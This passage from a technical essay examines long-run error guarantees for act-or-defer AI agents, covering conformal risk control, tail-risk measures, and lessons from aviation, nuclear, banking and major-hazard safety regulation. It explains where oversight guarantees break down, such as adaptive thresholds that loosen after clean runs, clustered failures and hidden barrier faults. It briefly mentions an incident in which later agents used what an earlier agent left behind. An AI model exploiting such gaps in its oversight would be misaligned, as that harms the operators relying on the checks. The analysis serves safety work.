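In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor are evaluated on the same inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to agents whose actions determine what they face next, in environments where some changes cannot be reversed. The agent must now earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. In the paper's simplest example, the agent has two untried actions. One leads to "Heaven", where every later round brings high reward, and the other to "Hell", where every later round brings low reward. Without help, the agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice.

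Some earlier work compares the agent with a good policy only in the situations the agent actually reaches. Every action in Hell is equally bad, so an agent stuck there performs perfectly by that measure. An error indicator has a similar weakness, because it can be 0 in every round after an irreparable error. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with the total the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same start. An agent in Hell then falls further behind in every round. This makes an average informative even about irreversible errors, because the loss recurs for the rest of the run and more rounds do not dilute it.

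The average shortfall in reward provably goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help. In outline, the total catastrophe risk limits how likely the agent is to end up somewhere the mentor would not have gone, and the agent can lose at most T rounds of reward by going there. The total shortfall is therefore at most T + 1 times the total risk. Since the total risk shrinks as T grows, so does the average shortfall.

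Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and finding one remains an open problem. Its guarantees also weaken quickly as situations become more complex. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, then after a million rounds, again ignoring constants, the bounds allow the agent to ask in about 53 per cent of rounds and still have a 53 per cent excess risk of catastrophe. An agent working with text and files faces situations that take far more than ten numbers to describe.

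### Weighting errors by severity

A simpler fix is to keep the average and give worse errors more weight. Lekeufack and colleagues' method already accepts any loss between 0 and 1. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) lists safety violations, factual errors and excess cost among the losses that a related method, conformal risk control, can handle.

Weighting works well when the worst loss is not much larger than the usual one. Suppose instead that a payment error usually costs £100 but could cost £10 million, and that the operator can afford to lose an average of £1 per decision. On a scale where the worst loss is 1, a routine error is 0.00001 and the target average loss is 0.0000001. Routine errors on 1 per cent of decisions would use up the whole allowance. One worst-case loss would use up the allowance for ten million decisions. A controller that started near its target would then have to defer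 for about the next ten million decisions, too late to prevent that loss.

A weighted average can also be the same for very different sequences of decisions. Over ten million decisions, 100,000 routine errors cost £10 million in total, and so does one worst-case loss. A firm that could pay for the routine errors as they occurred might not survive losing £10 million at once.

These methods also require someone to state the largest possible loss before deployment. In conformal risk control, as Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Conformal Risk Training*, the operator tests settings of the agent on N past cases and picks a setting λ that satisfies

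(B + L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ)) / (N + 1) ≤ α.

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss that case i would have caused at setting λ, and B, the largest possible loss, stands in for the unknown loss on the next case. If past and future cases are exchangeable and bolder settings never reduce the loss, the expected loss on the next case is at most α. Even if every past loss was zero, N + 1 must be at least B/α, which is ten million in the payment example.

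If the true worst loss is larger than the assumed bound B, the proof no longer applies, and the losses above B are the ones that matter most. Unbounded losses and heavy-tailed losses, where rare extreme values make up much of the total, remain open problems in this literature. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) leaves both to future work.

Operators can sometimes enforce a cap. If the payment system refuses any transfer above £500, no single decision can lose more than that, and meeting the same £1 target takes only 499 past cases without a loss. Yeh and colleagues also let the cap B depend on the setting, so that a cautious setting with lower limits gets a smaller cap. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) also notes that one cap for all settings can be much larger than what a cautious action could lose. Severity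 weighting therefore suits money and other quantities that a system can physically limit. It is much less suitable for wrong diagnoses, because someone must first decide how many wrong refunds are as bad as a patient's death.

### Measuring the worst outcomes

Finance has measures for the worst outcomes, and regulators make banks check some of these measures against actual trading results. Value at risk at the 99 per cent level is the smallest amount that no more than 1 per cent of losses exceed. Expected shortfall, which machine-learning papers usually call conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst 1 per cent of losses. The table applies these measures to two runs of 10,000 decisions that each lose £10,000 in total.

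| Measure | 200 errors of £50 | One error of £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per decision | £1 | £1 |
| Value at risk, 99 per cent level | £50 | £0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1 per cent | £50 | £100 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.01 per cent | £50 | £10,000 |

Value at risk makes the run with the large loss look safer because it doesn't measure the size of losses beyond its cut-off. Expected shortfall correctly ranks that run as riskier, but shows only a twofold difference until the tail is narrowed to the frequency of the large loss. It also gives the operator no information beyond the average if every error counts as 1 and errors are rarer than the tail, because it then equals the error rate divided by the fraction of outcomes in the tail.

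Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, optimise value at risk. Their method gives each action a certificate, a level of benefit that the outcome should reach, and allows at most a share α of certificates to fail. Within that limit, it maximises the average certificate. They prove that an agent can do this by building a suitable prediction set, finding the worst outcome in the set for each action, and choosing the action whose worst outcome is best.

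In an experiment with chest X-rays, a system had to choose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further tests. A policy that maximised average benefit chose no action for more than 60 per cent of COVID-19 patients. With α = 0.02, the cautious method reduced this to below 10 per cent and lowered the average benefit by less than 5 per cent.

The experiment shows that a policy can do well on average and still make many grave errors, though some of the gap comes from the scoring. The scoring deducted 10 points for leaving COVID-19 untreated and 8 for giving a healthy person antibiotics. A heavier penalty for missed cases would have made the average-maximising policy more careful too.

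The certificates hold only on average over all patients and actions. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues warn in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) that a risky action can look acceptable because safer decisions elsewhere offset it. If an agent reads 98 files and deletes 2, a 2 per cent error limit across all 100 actions allows both deletions to be wrong. Their method applies the limit separately to each kind of action, provided the agent chooses from a fixed list. Neither method limits how bad an outcome can be when a certificate fails, and both assume that new cases resemble the calibration sample.

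Expected shortfall does take account of how bad the failures are. Yeh and colleagues extend conformal risk control to it, again for exchangeable cases. Controlling it in a changing world is harder, because whether a loss belongs to the worst 1 per cent depends on all the other losses, so the operator cannot simply add up one number per round. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, solve this with an older formula, in which expected shortfall is the smallest value, over all possible cut-offs c, of

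c + (average of max(Rₜ − c, 0)) / (1 − β).

Rₜ is the loss in round t, and β is 0.99 for the worst 1 per cent of losses. Once the cut-off c is fixed, the expression is an ordinary average, which the usual kind of controller can control. The method therefore runs two updates at once, one to learn c and one to adjust how cautious the agent is. For any sequence of bounded losses, provided some setting brings every loss to its minimum, the expected shortfall over T rounds exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T.

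The permitted excess shrinks much faster for a plain average, as one over T, than for expected shortfall. The bound for expected shortfall also has a large constant. With losses between 0 and 1 and a 1 per cent tail, the terms in the proof put the permitted excess above 1, the largest possible loss, until the run passes six million rounds. For the 0.01 per cent tail that clearly separated the two runs in the table, the threshold is 600 trillion rounds. Chen and colleagues report that the method works in practice on investment portfolios and on toxic text from language models, but the proof alone would give a safety case almost no support for very rare losses. Expected shortfall also ignores the order of losses, so even a run that meets its target can have all its worst losses on the same day.

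## How do per-demand and per-hour failure targets differ from a long-run average?

Engineers design reactor shutdown systems and aircraft controls to meet numerical limits on dangerous failures. Those limits are also averages, so being an average doesn't by itself disqualify a long-run error guarantee as a safety claim. But the limits differ from a target error rate in what they count, the model of failure behind them, and the engineering duties that come with them.

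### The two IEC measures

The best-known limits come from IEC 61508, a standard for electronic and programmable safety systems published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They apply to a safety function, which is one protective job, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a pipeline gets too high. A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter in Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, explains that the IEC divides functions by how often demands occur. A low-demand function has to act no more than once a year, a high-demand function has to act more often, and a continuous function is always at work.

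For low-demand functions, the measure is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand, which is the probability that the function is out of action, averaged over time. A valve that almost never moves can seize and stay seized unnoticed until the next test or emergency. Suppose such hidden faults occur at a rate of two per million hours and a technician tests the valve once a year. The probability that it has seized is close to zero just after a test, about 1.7 per cent just before the next one, and about 0.87 per cent on average. If dangerous pressure builds up once in 20 years, multiplying that rate by the average probability gives one uncontrolled event in about 2,300 years.

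For high-demand and continuous functions, the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. When demands are frequent, one will probably occur before anyone can repair a fault. In *Calculation of PFH*, Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of a system with one demand a week and a fault that takes 24 hours to repair. Even if the fault is detected immediately, there is about a 14 per cent chance that a demand occurs before the repair is finished. With several demands an hour, nearly every dangerous failure leads to a hazardous event, so the failure rate is the relevant measure.

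The standard has four safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the strictest. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* (Ladkin, 2017) quotes their limits from the 2010 edition.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
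| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

The loosest per-hour limit, 10⁻⁵, is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, about 11 years of continuous operation. Ladkin explains that the level 4 bands have lower ends because the standard does not let anyone claim a lower figure.

### One in a billion flight hours

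Aviation sets stricter limits on how often failures may occur when their outcomes are more severe. In its guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failure conditions, which would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane, to have an average probability per flight hour on the order of one in a billion or less. The limit is about one in ten million for hazardous conditions, which could seriously injure or kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for major ones, which significantly reduce safety margins.

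The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They therefore wanted system failures to cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Since adding up every hazard was impractical, they assumed that an aeroplane had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total. The limit therefore applies to each condition separately, so an AI agent with a thousand ways of causing a catastrophe could meet it for each one and still exceed the Concorde total tenfold.

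### Averages with conditions attached

The FAA defines its average as the number of times a condition is expected to occur over the whole life of every aeroplane of a type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. Neither this rate nor the IEC's per-demand figure shows when failures occur. The valve in the example meets level 2 on average, although its chance of failing is above level 2's 1 per cent limit for the last five months before each test.

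Per-demand and per-hour targets count only dangerous failures of a defined function, whereas a long-run average error guarantee usually counts every error equally, whether the agent misspells a name or wipes a disk. The targets are also predictions. An engineer who claims a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is stating a probability that depends on a model of how failures happen. The adaptive methods described earlier bound the errors that actually occur, for any sequence of data.

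The usual model assumes that failures arrive independently at a constant rate. Under this model, at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance of two failures on any given day is about one in 35 million. Bursts are unlikely because of this assumption, not because of the average. If the assumption is wrong, a per-hour target allows clusters of failures just as a target error rate does.

Both bodies therefore require engineers to look for reasons failures might not be independent. Rausand and Lundteigen show how much a common cause can matter when two devices back each other up. Suppose each device develops a hidden fault once in a million hours, and a technician tests both once a year. If the faults are independent, the pair fails about 9 times in a billion hours, which is within level 4. If 5 per cent of faults disable both devices, the rate is about 58 in a billion hours, and the pair drops to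 level 3. If every fault disables both, the second device adds nothing and the pair only reaches level 1. Two copies of one AI model that check each other's work may be close to this last case.

The FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, and it treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Meeting the numerical limit is also not enough if experience suggests that the failure condition can occur. Since 2024, US aviation rules have also placed separate limits on hidden failures. Under the IEC standard, a low calculated failure rate is not enough either. Some complex components need a backup whatever their calculated rate, and higher safety levels require closer examination of how the manufacturer designed, built and tested the system.

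A proof that an agent's average error rate approaches 1 per cent gives no reason to expect that dangerous errors will be rare or spread out.

### From errors to dangerous failures

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, which makes 10 errors an hour. To find its rate of dangerous failures, multiply by the share of errors that are dangerous:

dangerous failures per hour = actions per hour × error rate × dangerous share.

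An agent meets even the loosest IEC limit, 10⁻⁵ per hour, only if fewer than one in a million of its errors are dangerous. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 requires fewer than one in a billion. The aviation figure for a catastrophic condition would allow one in ten billion.

Now suppose that one error in a thousand is dangerous. The agent then has a dangerous failure every 100 hours, a rate a thousand times the loosest limit. To meet that limit by lowering the error rate alone, the operator would have to cut it from 1 per cent to below 0.001 per cent. The operator could instead add a barrier, a separate safeguard that stops an agent's error from becoming harm. The barrier would have to miss fewer than one dangerous error in a thousand. Each dangerous error is a demand on the barrier. With about 88 demands a year, the barrier is a high-demand function, so the IEC would judge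 it per hour.

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the share of errors that are dangerous, and a change in the agent's tasks could multiply that share by a hundred without changing the error rate. Counting only dangerous failures as errors would not solve this, because the adaptive method always permits at least one, as it did with catastrophes earlier, and one dangerous failure would use up the allowance here for 100,000 hours.

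### What counts as a demand or an hour?

A pipeline valve faces a demand when the pressure passes a set value, and an instrument can record each demand. For an act-or-defer agent, the natural safety function is deferral, and a demand is a decision that the agent would get dangerously wrong if it acted alone. The controller is needed because nobody can list those decisions beforehand.

The choice of denominator changes the result. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 decisions would be dangerous if the agent acted alone, and the controller defers 400 of them. The agent makes 100 dangerous errors, or 0.1 per cent of all decisions, which is well within a 1 per cent target. But the safety function failed on 100 of its 500 demands, or 20 per cent, which is twice the loosest IEC limit. Adding harmless decisions would lower the average error rate without changing the 20 per cent failure rate.

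Some demands also last a long time. In an example from *Concepts and Requirements*, a fire pump has a 2 per cent chance of not starting and then a 1 per cent chance per hour of breaking down, so it fails in about 5 per cent of three-hour fires. A program that monitors an agent through a long task must keep working until the end, so an operator who counts each task as one demand needs to include failures partway through.

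Per-hour targets raise similar problems. In a hypothetical deployment, an operator runs 200 copies of an agent side by side for 1,000 hours, and each copy takes 1,000 actions an hour in tasks of 100 actions. Of the 200 million actions, 20,000 are irreversible, and one of those does serious harm. One event is far too few to establish a rate, but if the rate held in the long run, the operator could report it in several ways.

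| Unit | Number of units | Dangerous failures per unit | Level it would appear to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, as a demand | 200 million | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | Beyond level 4 |
| Task, as a demand | 2 million | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Beyond level 4 |
| Irreversible action, as a demand | 20,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Level 4 |
| Hour of one copy's running time | 200,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Level 1 |
| Hour on the clock, for the whole fleet | 1,000 | 10⁻³ | None |

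The IEC's rule on demand rates excludes the first three rows because each copy takes an irreversible action about once every ten hours. That is far more often than once a year, so the per-hour measure applies. The FAA divides by the hours of the whole fleet, which is a precedent for adding up the hours of each copy. But each aeroplane carries its own passengers, while 200 agents may all work on one company's database, so the relevant rate for that company is failures across all the agents per hour of clock time.

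An hour of agent operation is also a less consistent unit than a flight hour. If faster hardware lets the agent take twice as many actions in an hour, its failure rate per hour doubles even though its decisions are no worse. If the agent works for 8 hours a day and the operator counts all 24 as operating hours, the rate appears to fall by two-thirds.

When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA does not let the manufacturer spread the risk over the whole flight. Suppose a fault can cause a crash only during landing, with a probability of 5 in a billion per landing. Spread over a ten-hour flight, this would be 0.5 in a billion per hour, which is within the limit of 1 in a billion. The FAA instead tells manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, which gives 5 in a billion and fails. An equivalent rule for agents would count only the time when they have permission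 to do something dangerous, such as making payments or changing a live system.

### Does the per-demand figure make sense for software?

IEC 61508's per-demand measure suits hardware, which decays and gets tested and repaired. Bertrand Ricque asked whether the measure is related to the statistical models engineers use for software, and Ladkin, a specialist in safety-critical software, took up the question.

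Ladkin argues that the IEC's measure, average unavailability, does not capture how software fails. Software fails because its design mishandles some input, not because it wears out, and it will mishandle the same input every time. Average unavailability concerns only whether a function is ready to act, and a program that acts wrongly was still ready. Ladkin concludes that a program that is always ready scores zero, however often its answers are wrong. By this reasoning, a shutdown program that was always ready but mishandled one emergency in ten would have a perfect score.

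A note to the IEC's definition also includes failures that the demand itself causes, with a certain probability per demand, and wrong answers from software could arguably count as such failures. Even if they do, the useful quantity for software is the chance that it fails when a demand arrives, and engineers need a different model to estimate it.

Ladkin defends a model called a Bernoulli process, a series of trials like tosses of a single coin. Each trial succeeds or fails, the chance of failure stays the same, and earlier results don't affect later ones. The program may be predictable, but its inputs are random. If it mishandles one kind of emergency, and one emergency in a thousand is of that kind, its probability of failure on demand is 0.001. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, another chapter by Ladkin, reports that this approach has succeeded in assessing protection software for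 British nuclear power stations.

Software can also be unavailable, for example when it freezes or restarts. In *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, Ladkin treats such periods as a separate process in which every demand fails. If the program above were frozen for 1 per cent of the time and demands arrived at random, it would fail on about 1.1 per cent of demands, mostly because of freezing rather than wrong answers.

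The per-hour measure carries over more easily. If software runs continuously and its failures arrive independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), Ladkin finds that this rate is exactly the IEC's per-hour figure. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin (2016) complains that the standard's annex on software statistics has confused this model with the per-demand model for nearly twenty years.

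Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the whole approach for most software. They describe a program that adds one to a stored counter each time it runs. After 65,535 correct runs, the counter returns to zero and the next run fails. A tester who had seen only the correct runs would be very confident in a program about to fail. In another example, a program runs without error for four years and then fails on 29 February.

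In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that these examples break the model's assumptions and so cannot discredit it. The runs with the counter are not independent, because each one changes the state in which the next begins. Engineers avoid this by resetting the program to a known state before every trial. As for the leap year, Ladkin says that statistical evaluation does not usually support confidence about an input the software has never processed.

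Ladkin is right about the mathematics, but his defence narrows the range of software it applies to. Daniels and Tudor's examples are ordinary faults, and a tester who does not know about the counter cannot tell that the trials are dependent. The two sides disagree mainly about how often real software meets the conditions for applying the mathematics, since they largely agree on what those conditions are.

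Aviation mostly avoids assigning failure rates to software. Daniels and Tudor point out that DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, does not let engineers treat a software level as a failure rate. For complex systems, the FAA accepts planned checks on requirements, design and testing, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. These checks relate to a probability only indirectly. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain that good assurance gives confidence that faults are rare, from which engineers infer that failures are improbable. An operator therefore can't cite aviation's figure of one in a billion as a measured software failure rate.

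### What an adapting agent breaks

Ladkin's example of suitable software is a simplified reactor shutdown device. It monitors one input line, issues one command if the signal stays high for a set time, and then clears all its memory. An AI agent under an adaptive controller differs from this device in almost every way relevant to the model.

The agent's chance of failure changes by design, because the controller moves the threshold after every outcome. Normally, a long run without failures makes a low failure probability more credible. Under adaptive conformal inference, such a run also loosens the threshold, as in the earlier example of 5,000 clean rounds, so the agent now in service is less cautious than it was during the run.

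The trials also depend on one another, because the threshold, the agent's memory and any files it keeps carry information from one decision to the next. Resetting the agent does not reset its environment. In the AISI incident, later agents used what an earlier one had left behind.

The mix of inputs may change too, as users find new tasks for the agent or attackers look for requests that it mishandles. When the developer updates the underlying model, the old record comes from a different product. Daniels and Tudor insist that a reliability claim covers only the version that engineers tested, unless they can justify applying the evidence to another version.

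Running many copies briefly does not replace running one copy for a long time. Daniels and Tudor observe that a million copies running for an hour each provide no evidence that the software will work for two hours. This lack of evidence is a serious problem for agents that accumulate notes and context over days, because their later hours may be unlike their first.

An operator could restore some of these conditions by fixing the model version, clearing the agent's memory after each task and freezing the threshold. But the proof of the long-run average error guarantee relies on the threshold moving, so it no longer applies if the threshold is frozen. A more promising option is to make the per-demand or per-hour claim about a simple barrier outside the agent, such as a program that refuses payments above a limit and resets after each request. Even then, the agent determines which requests reach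 the barrier, so the barrier's chance of failure can change when the agent's behaviour changes.

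## How do regulators limit dangerous periods that an average hides?

Regulators who rely on averages often add other limits, because an average can look good while one aircraft, reactor or bank goes through a dangerous period. A US aviation rule that took effect in September 2024 does this very explicitly.

### One failure from catastrophe

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) sets limits on latent failures, which nobody detects when they happen. An aircraft with a latent failure may fly normally, but it has lost a layer of protection, and one more failure could bring it down. The 2022 proposal for *System Safety Assessments* gives the example of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that took off in 1991 with an undetected contaminated valve in a thrust reverser, a device that slows the aircraft after landing. The contamination and a later short circuit together caused the reverser to deploy in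 flight, and the crash killed 223 people.

The proposal distinguishes average risk, which is the risk on a typical flight across all aircraft of one model, from specific risk, which is the risk on a given flight with a particular condition such as a latent failure. The older rules limited the average, so an airline could unknowingly send out an aircraft that was one failure away from catastrophe. The FAA found several more such cases when it reviewed past reports of faults in service. In one, a fire extinguisher switch had failed without anyone noticing, so an engine fire could have burned out of control.

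The new rule applies when two failures together would cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show three things:

1. It is impractical to add more fault tolerance, such as another backup or a monitor that would reveal the hidden failure.
2. Once a hidden failure is present, the remaining chance of catastrophe is "remote", which the FAA puts at about one in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
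3. For each failure that could complete the catastrophe, the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it add up to no more than one in a thousand.

Engineers calculate the probability of a hidden failure by multiplying its failure rate by the longest time it could go undetected, which is usually the time between inspections. A part that fails four times in a million hours and is inspected every 1,000 hours has a probability of 0.004, four times the limit of 0.001. Inspecting it every 250 hours would just meet the limit.

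### Four designs with the same average

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a backup fails undetected and the main part then fails. The average risk per flight hour is the chance that the backup has already failed multiplied by the main part's hourly failure rate. All four designs below have an average risk of one in a billion per flight hour, the FAA's limit for a catastrophic condition.

| Design | Chance that the backup has failed unnoticed | Hourly risk of catastrophe once it has | Does it meet both numerical limits? |
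|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | No, the remaining risk is too high |
| B | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | No, the backup is missing too often |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Yes |
| D | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |

In design A, an aircraft without its backup has 100,000 times the fleet's average risk of catastrophe. If it flies for 500 hours before the next inspection, it has about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The fleet still meets the average requirement because so few aircraft are in this state.

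Design B never reaches such a high risk, but one aircraft in a hundred flies without a backup, so its safety depends heavily on the estimate that the main part fails only once in ten million hours. If the part really failed once in 100,000 hours, the average risk would be 100 in a billion for design B and 10 in a billion for design C. The limit on hidden failures therefore also partly protects against a wrong estimate.

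Designs C and D come from the FAA's guidance, which also works through a more complicated system with seven combinations of failures. Their combined risk is about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, so the system meets the average limit, but it fails the new rule in two ways. One hidden failure has a probability of 0.004, which is too high. After a different hidden failure, the failure of either of two parts could cause the catastrophe, and their combined failure rate of three per 100,000 hours is also too high.

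The limit on specific risk is 10,000 times looser than the limit on the average. The FAA accepted it on the advice of an industry working group, which had found that parts in such systems typically are this reliable. A stricter limit could have forced manufacturers to redesign systems with acceptable safety records. The group also found that the probability of a hidden failure between inspections very rarely exceeded one in a thousand. Both numbers reflect what good designs already achieved rather than a calculation of how much short-term risk passengers should accept.

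A limit on hidden failures is of little use unless someone looks for them. The 2024 rule requires manufacturers to set mandatory maintenance tasks where needed to prevent dangerous conditions. It also requires aircraft to warn the crew about unsafe conditions in time to act. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring to periodic inspections where monitoring is practical and reliable, because a failure can go undiscovered for hundreds of hours between inspections.

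### Reactors during maintenance

Nuclear regulators have a similar problem when plants take safety equipment out of service. A common average is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage a reactor's core. EDF Energy calculated 7.1 in ten million per year for the UK EPR reactor design. That figure includes periods when equipment is unavailable because of repairs or preventive maintenance, so it averages ordinary days with riskier ones.

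A preliminary analysis from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a risky period at Three Mile Island 1 in January 1993. While the reactor ran at full power, an operator set valves so that river water bypassed both decay-heat coolers. For about three hours, several safety systems could not have shed their heat if the plant had needed them.

Suppose a reactor with the UK EPR's core damage frequency spends three hours, or 0.03 per cent of a year, in a state that makes core damage a hundred times as likely. Its annual core damage frequency rises from 7.1 to about 7.3 in ten million, a change few people would notice.

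Averages for individual pieces of equipment can also hide periods when several are out of service at once. Suppose either of two pumps can cool a reactor, and each needs ten hours of maintenance. If technicians service them on different days, the reactor always has a working pump. If they service both at once, it has none for ten hours. Each pump has the same average availability in both cases, so the plant needs to assess its configuration, meaning the combination of equipment that is out of service.

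The US maintenance rule requires nuclear plant operators to assess and manage the added risk before they start maintenance. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), an edition of NUMARC 93-01, explains how to do this. The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) endorses a later edition, with clarifications. Plants may use other methods if the NRC accepts them.

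Plant operators can measure a configuration by its risk at each moment or by the total risk it adds before they restore the equipment. Raising the risk a hundredfold for three hours adds as much total risk as raising it tenfold for 33 hours, but the shorter configuration is ten times as dangerous while it lasts. A limit on total risk alone would therefore allow very dangerous configurations if they were short enough. Milder ones could continue indefinitely if regulators limited only the risk at each moment. If a planned configuration is too risky, the operator can postpone other work, restore equipment sooner or arrange a temporary backup.

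Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation also has a time-at-risk principle, which calls for sufficient control of radiological hazards at all times. An operator therefore cannot justify poor protection solely because it will be brief. The same reasoning would apply to a company that switches off human approval of an agent's actions for one busy afternoon. This would hardly affect the annual error rate, but the agent could do serious damage that afternoon.

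### Bad days at banks

Banking supervisors limit bad periods by counting the days on which a bank's losses exceed its own risk estimate and requiring the bank to hold more capital if there are too many. A bank that calculates value at risk at the 99 per cent level should lose more than that amount on only about 1 per cent of days. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, calls for a count of these days, known as exceptions, over 250 trading days. The count places the bank in a green, yellow or red zone.

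A sound model averages 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, but the number varies by chance. Suppose the yellow zone starts at five exceptions and the red zone at ten. If exceptions are independent, a sound model has about an 11 per cent chance of leaving the green zone and a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching the red one. A bad model with a true exception rate of 2 per cent has about a 44 per cent chance of staying in the green zone.

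Despite this imprecision, the moving window prevents a bank from offsetting new exceptions with clean days from years ago, because exceptions and clean days both leave the count after 250 days. Under adaptive conformal inference, by contrast, 5,000 clean rounds allowed the agent in an earlier example to make 53 errors in a row.

The count still ignores order. Four exceptions on consecutive days and four spread over the year put a bank in the same zone, although the first pattern suggests that the bank reacts too slowly when markets change. In *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998), Peter Christoffersen proposed a test that can distinguish the two patterns by comparing the exception rate on days after an exception with the rate on days after a normal day. If exceptions are independent, the two rates should be about the same.

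To judge whether a difference is larger than luck would explain, the test calculates

LR = 2 ln(L₁ / L₀).

L₀ is the probability of the observed sequence if every day has the same exception rate, and L₁ is its probability if the two kinds of day have different rates. The test uses the best-fitting rates in each case. In a long record of independent exceptions, LR exceeds 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time.

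Suppose four exceptions occur in a row in the middle of a 250-day record. Three of the four are followed by another exception the next day, compared with only one of the 245 normal days before the record's final day. LR is about 23.5, which is strong evidence of clustering. If the four exceptions are months apart, LR is about 0.13. The 3.84 threshold is approximate with only four exceptions, but the first result is far above it and the second far below.

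This test can also miss clusters because it compares each day only with the next. If the four exceptions fall on alternate days within about a week, LR is again 0.13. An operator who applied the test to an agent could likewise miss errors that clustered within an hour but rarely followed one another directly. Testing by hour, or using a method that measures the gaps between errors, would be more informative.

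Neither the number nor the order of value-at-risk exceptions shows how large the losses are. The Basel Committee later moved its capital rules for market risk from value at risk to expected shortfall, which accounts for the size of the worst losses. Supervisors still count exceptions to check banks' models.

### Many deaths at once

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. Risk analysts call this societal risk, as distinct from the risk to any one person. The expected number of deaths per year cannot measure it. A site with a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills one person has the same expected number of deaths, 0.01 a year, as a site with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100.

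Regulators can distinguish between these sites by limiting how often large accidents may happen. Suppose a regulator allows accidents that kill ten or more people no more than once in 100,000 years. The first site meets this limit because its accidents kill only one person. The second exceeds it tenfold, so the regulator can require that site to reduce its risk even though both have the same average.

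Such a limit depends on what counts as one accident. If a shared fault makes 700 agents each delete one customer's records on the same morning, an operator could report 700 small incidents, none near the threshold. Counting them as one event with 700 victims would be more accurate, because they have one cause and the customers all need help at the same time. A criterion for large accidents could therefore address the clustering described earlier, provided that the regulator groups failures by cause.

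### What carries over to agents

The four fields share a pattern, though not every field has every part of it.

| Field | Average | Limit on bad periods | Treatment of severity | Forced response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Catastrophic conditions per flight hour | Limits on hidden failures and on the risk that remains | Stricter limits for worse outcomes | Mandatory maintenance and crew warnings |
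| Nuclear power | Core damage per year | Assessment of each maintenance configuration | The average counts only severe accidents | Postpone work, restore equipment or add a backup |
| Banking | Share of days with an exception | Exceptions in 250 days | Expected shortfall | More capital |
| Major accidents | Expected deaths per year | None in the HSE criterion | Separate limit on accidents with many deaths | Reduce the risk |

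A long-run average error guarantee provides only the first part and, because the controller makes an agent defer more after errors, a weak form of the last. It has no counterpart to the FAA's limit on how dangerous an aircraft may be after a hidden failure. An operator could add one by asking how much harm the agent could do if its main barrier had failed unnoticed.

Without a barrier, the agent in the previous section would have a dangerous failure every 100 hours. If those failures were catastrophic, the remaining risk would be 1,000 times the aviation limit. Checking the barrier more often would lower the average risk but not the risk while the barrier was broken. To reduce that second risk, the operator would need another barrier, a more reliable agent or tighter permissions.

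The analogy to AI agents is weakest for numerical limits. Aviation's limits came from years of experience with valves, switches and similar parts, and engineers can list the combinations of failures that would cause a crash. Nobody has a comparable list for an agent that works with text, files and other software. Averages are uncertain even in the older fields. An NRC report on core damage frequency devotes one section to the size of the uncertainties and another to whether model-based estimates are better than global accident statistics.

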